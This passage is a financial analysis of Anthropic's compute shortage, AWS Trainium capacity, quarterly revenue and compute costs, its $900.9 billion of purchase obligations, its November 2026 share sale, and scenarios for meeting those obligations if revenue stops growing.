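Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the third-quarter earnings call that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). At that rate, it would install about 2.25 million a year, or 1.6 million between 20 April and 31 December. If a little over half were Trainium chips and each needed about 1 kilowatt, as estimated earlier for Trainium2, they would add up to roughly 0.8 or 0.9 gigawatts. On those assumptions, Amazon could reach the target only by giving Anthropic nearly all of its new Trainium capacity. It would have more to spare if Trainium3 uses more power per chip or if Trainium's share of new chips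 has grown.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest a limit on how much capacity Amazon could have added. The company's compute bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter, of which $5.0 billion was for short-term compute, leaving $4.86 billion for all its longer-term suppliers. The second-quarter bill was about $5.6 billion, including at most $2.5 billion for SpaceX. Spending on longer-term suppliers therefore rose by no more than about $1.8 billion. At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, the bottom of Amodei's range, that would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts of extra capacity for the quarter across all these suppliers, not just AWS. If Trainium costs half as much, it would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon could have been on schedule, but this is only an upper limit, and it depends on a price that neither company has disclosed.

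Amazon itself was short of capacity. In July it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $20 billion, to about $220 billion, because memory and other components had become more expensive. Jassy still expected demand to exceed AWS's capacity in 2026 and 2027, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by late October AWS had sold its capacity for the rest of the year and most of 2027. Customers' commitments to Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to 鲍's Chinese-language account of the October call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

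The April agreement looks well timed, since a customer that waited until October would have found little AWS capacity available before 2028. That scarcity also means Anthropic could not count on Amazon for much extra capacity at short notice.

### Whether Claude was still short of compute

Anthropic's compute spending rose 77 per cent between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 47 per cent. In the spring, revenue had grown faster than compute spending. Some of the third-quarter increase in spending went to higher prices or research, so the capacity for serving customers may have grown by much less than 77 per cent.

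Revenue growth had slowed sharply, from 144 per cent in the second quarter. A chip shortage could have caused this by limiting sales, but there are other explanations. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had for a time compared poorly with rivals such as OpenAI's, and notes claims that customers use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Price cuts also suggest that the shortage had eased. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue growth would have been about 52 per cent. A company turning customers away has little reason to cut prices, although Anthropic may have had to respond to cheaper rivals.

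Claude Code's uptime had not improved in the 90 days to 10 June, but that period includes some of the worst weeks of the spring, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of the new chips.

Anthropic still needed compute badly enough to pay extra for it. In the spring it had dealt with the shortage mainly by limiting use, but by the third quarter it was mainly renting expensive capacity. This change helped subscribers but lowered the company's profit margin.

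### The price of speed

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic blames the loss mainly on short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion, and on a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, which added $2.0 billion in charges that used no cash.

Short-term compute was only part of the reason for Anthropic's operating loss. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even had short-term compute cost 12 per cent less. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes donation charges and share-based pay, rose slightly, but the adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge, unrelated to the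 cost of running Claude, for the rise in value of Anthropic's convertible notes.

The table compares revenue with the cost of compute and infrastructure. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 are approximate because they come partly from ratios and half-year totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
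| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | at least $2.9 billion | more than $1.43 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

Spending 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue was still low for Anthropic, which had spent $2.51 in early 2025. But compute costs rose by 79 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters, up from 32 cents between the first and second.

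The shortage partly explains the low cost in the second quarter. Anthropic was selling as much as it could from a limited number of chips, which helped its margins but hurt customers who reached their limits. When it added capacity in the summer, it had to pay for the new chips whether or not customers used them all.

Renting late can still be cheaper than ordering too much. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium it pays for short-term compute. If it is 50 per cent, the $5.0 billion of capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under a multi-year contract, so Anthropic paid an extra $1.7 billion for the quarter. If it had ordered the same capacity years ahead and demand had not appeared, it would have owed $3.3 billion every quarter for chips it didn't need. On these numbers, two quarters of paying the premium cost about as much as one quarter of idle chips.

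This comparison excludes the customers who left for good and the sales Anthropic lost in March and April. It also holds only if somebody has spare chips to rent, and Anthropic was lucky that SpaceX had a whole data centre available.

### $900.9 billion of obligations

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic sees only a one-in-ten chance of growing more slowly than in a 10th-percentile scenario, so if it bought exactly enough compute for that scenario, it would run short about nine times out of ten. It may have bought more than that, because it could also use cash from investors to pay for chips.

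By November 2026 Anthropic had made much larger commitments. Its 2 November amendment put its purchase and lease obligations at $895.4 billion, and its 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure.

| When payment is expected | Amount |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| From then until the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion |
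| Mostly 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion |

The amount due in the first twelve months is more than three times the roughly $22 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the previous twelve, and slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion.

The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These payments, which include the later TPU order, bring Anthropic's planned spending to more than $1 trillion.

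About $213.8 billion of the commitments, nearly a quarter of the total on 2 November, was for arrangements that Anthropic or the supplier could end or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The rest would be much harder to get out of, and some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use.

In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, about 15 per cent of what it owed for the twelve months from 30 September. In its prospectus, quoted by Kahn, Anthropic told investors to expect its revenue growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period". The shortage of early 2026 could therefore become an excess of capacity, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

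### The share sale

The stock market listing in November gave Anthropic much more money to cover that risk. It sold the shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the sale price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were willing to pay for Anthropic's growth even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

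The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June and the most of any company in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic later reported proceeds of $91.6 billion. The difference probably came from extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Such options usually cover up to 15 per cent more shares, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion before fees.

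Anthropic had also received about $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to suppliers. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Sean. Together these total about $250 billion, or three and a half times the obligations due in the first twelve months. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused credit.

### If revenue stops growing

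Suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level, $67.8 billion a year, from October 2026 onwards. The company's adjusted profit implies that it spends about $18.2 billion a year on everything except compute, leaving out donation charges and pay in shares. If the obligations cover all of its compute spending, the cash shortfall in the first year is

$70.7 billion + $18.2 billion − $67.8 billion = $21.1 billion.

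Anthropic could easily afford this. The later years are harder, because the $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic would need revenue of about $135 billion a year, twice the third-quarter rate, to cover that and its other costs without using its savings.

The next table extends the calculation to the end of 2030, starting with $250 billion and assuming no new investment or borrowing. It also includes two cases in which revenue drops immediately and stays lower. In the last column, Anthropic avoids half of the $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable commitments, and all the savings fall between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Half is an illustrative figure, because the exact timing of these payments is not public.

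| Revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | If Anthropic pays every obligation | If it avoids $107 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67.8 billion a year | $21 billion | About $9 billion left at the end of 2030 | About $116 billion left |
| A quarter lower | $38 billion | Money runs out in spring 2030 | About $44 billion left |
| Half as much | $55 billion | Money runs out in late summer 2029 | Money runs out in summer 2030 |

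Even if its revenue never grew again, Anthropic could pay its bills for about four years, though it would use almost all of its money. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the situation would be much more dangerous, and cancelling contracts would delay the problem by only about a year.

The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. Anthropic would cut other spending long before its money ran out, and it could use idle chips for research. It could also end its SpaceX agreements by about the end of May 2027, saving roughly $12 billion by the end of September 2027.

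The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. It leaves out the later TPU order, taxes and interest. If Claude's sales fell by half, Anthropic's share price would probably fall too, making it more expensive to raise money when the company most needed it. Rivals with spare chips would probably also cut their prices, so Anthropic could lose revenue even if people used Claude just as much.

Revenue doesn't have to grow nearly as fast as it did in 2026 to prevent all this. At the third quarter's pace, it would double in under six months, and Anthropic has a year before its average bill rises to $117 billion. But Anthropic then has to keep revenue at that level or higher for more than three years, even though customers can leave at short notice and the price of a token keeps falling.

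The AWS agreement accounts for only a small part of the risk. The minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, or about $47 billion by the end of 2030, roughly a tenth of everything Anthropic expects to pay by then. Anthropic can't cancel the commitment if demand falls, but it could afford the payments even if its revenue fell by half, provided it could get out of enough of its other contracts.
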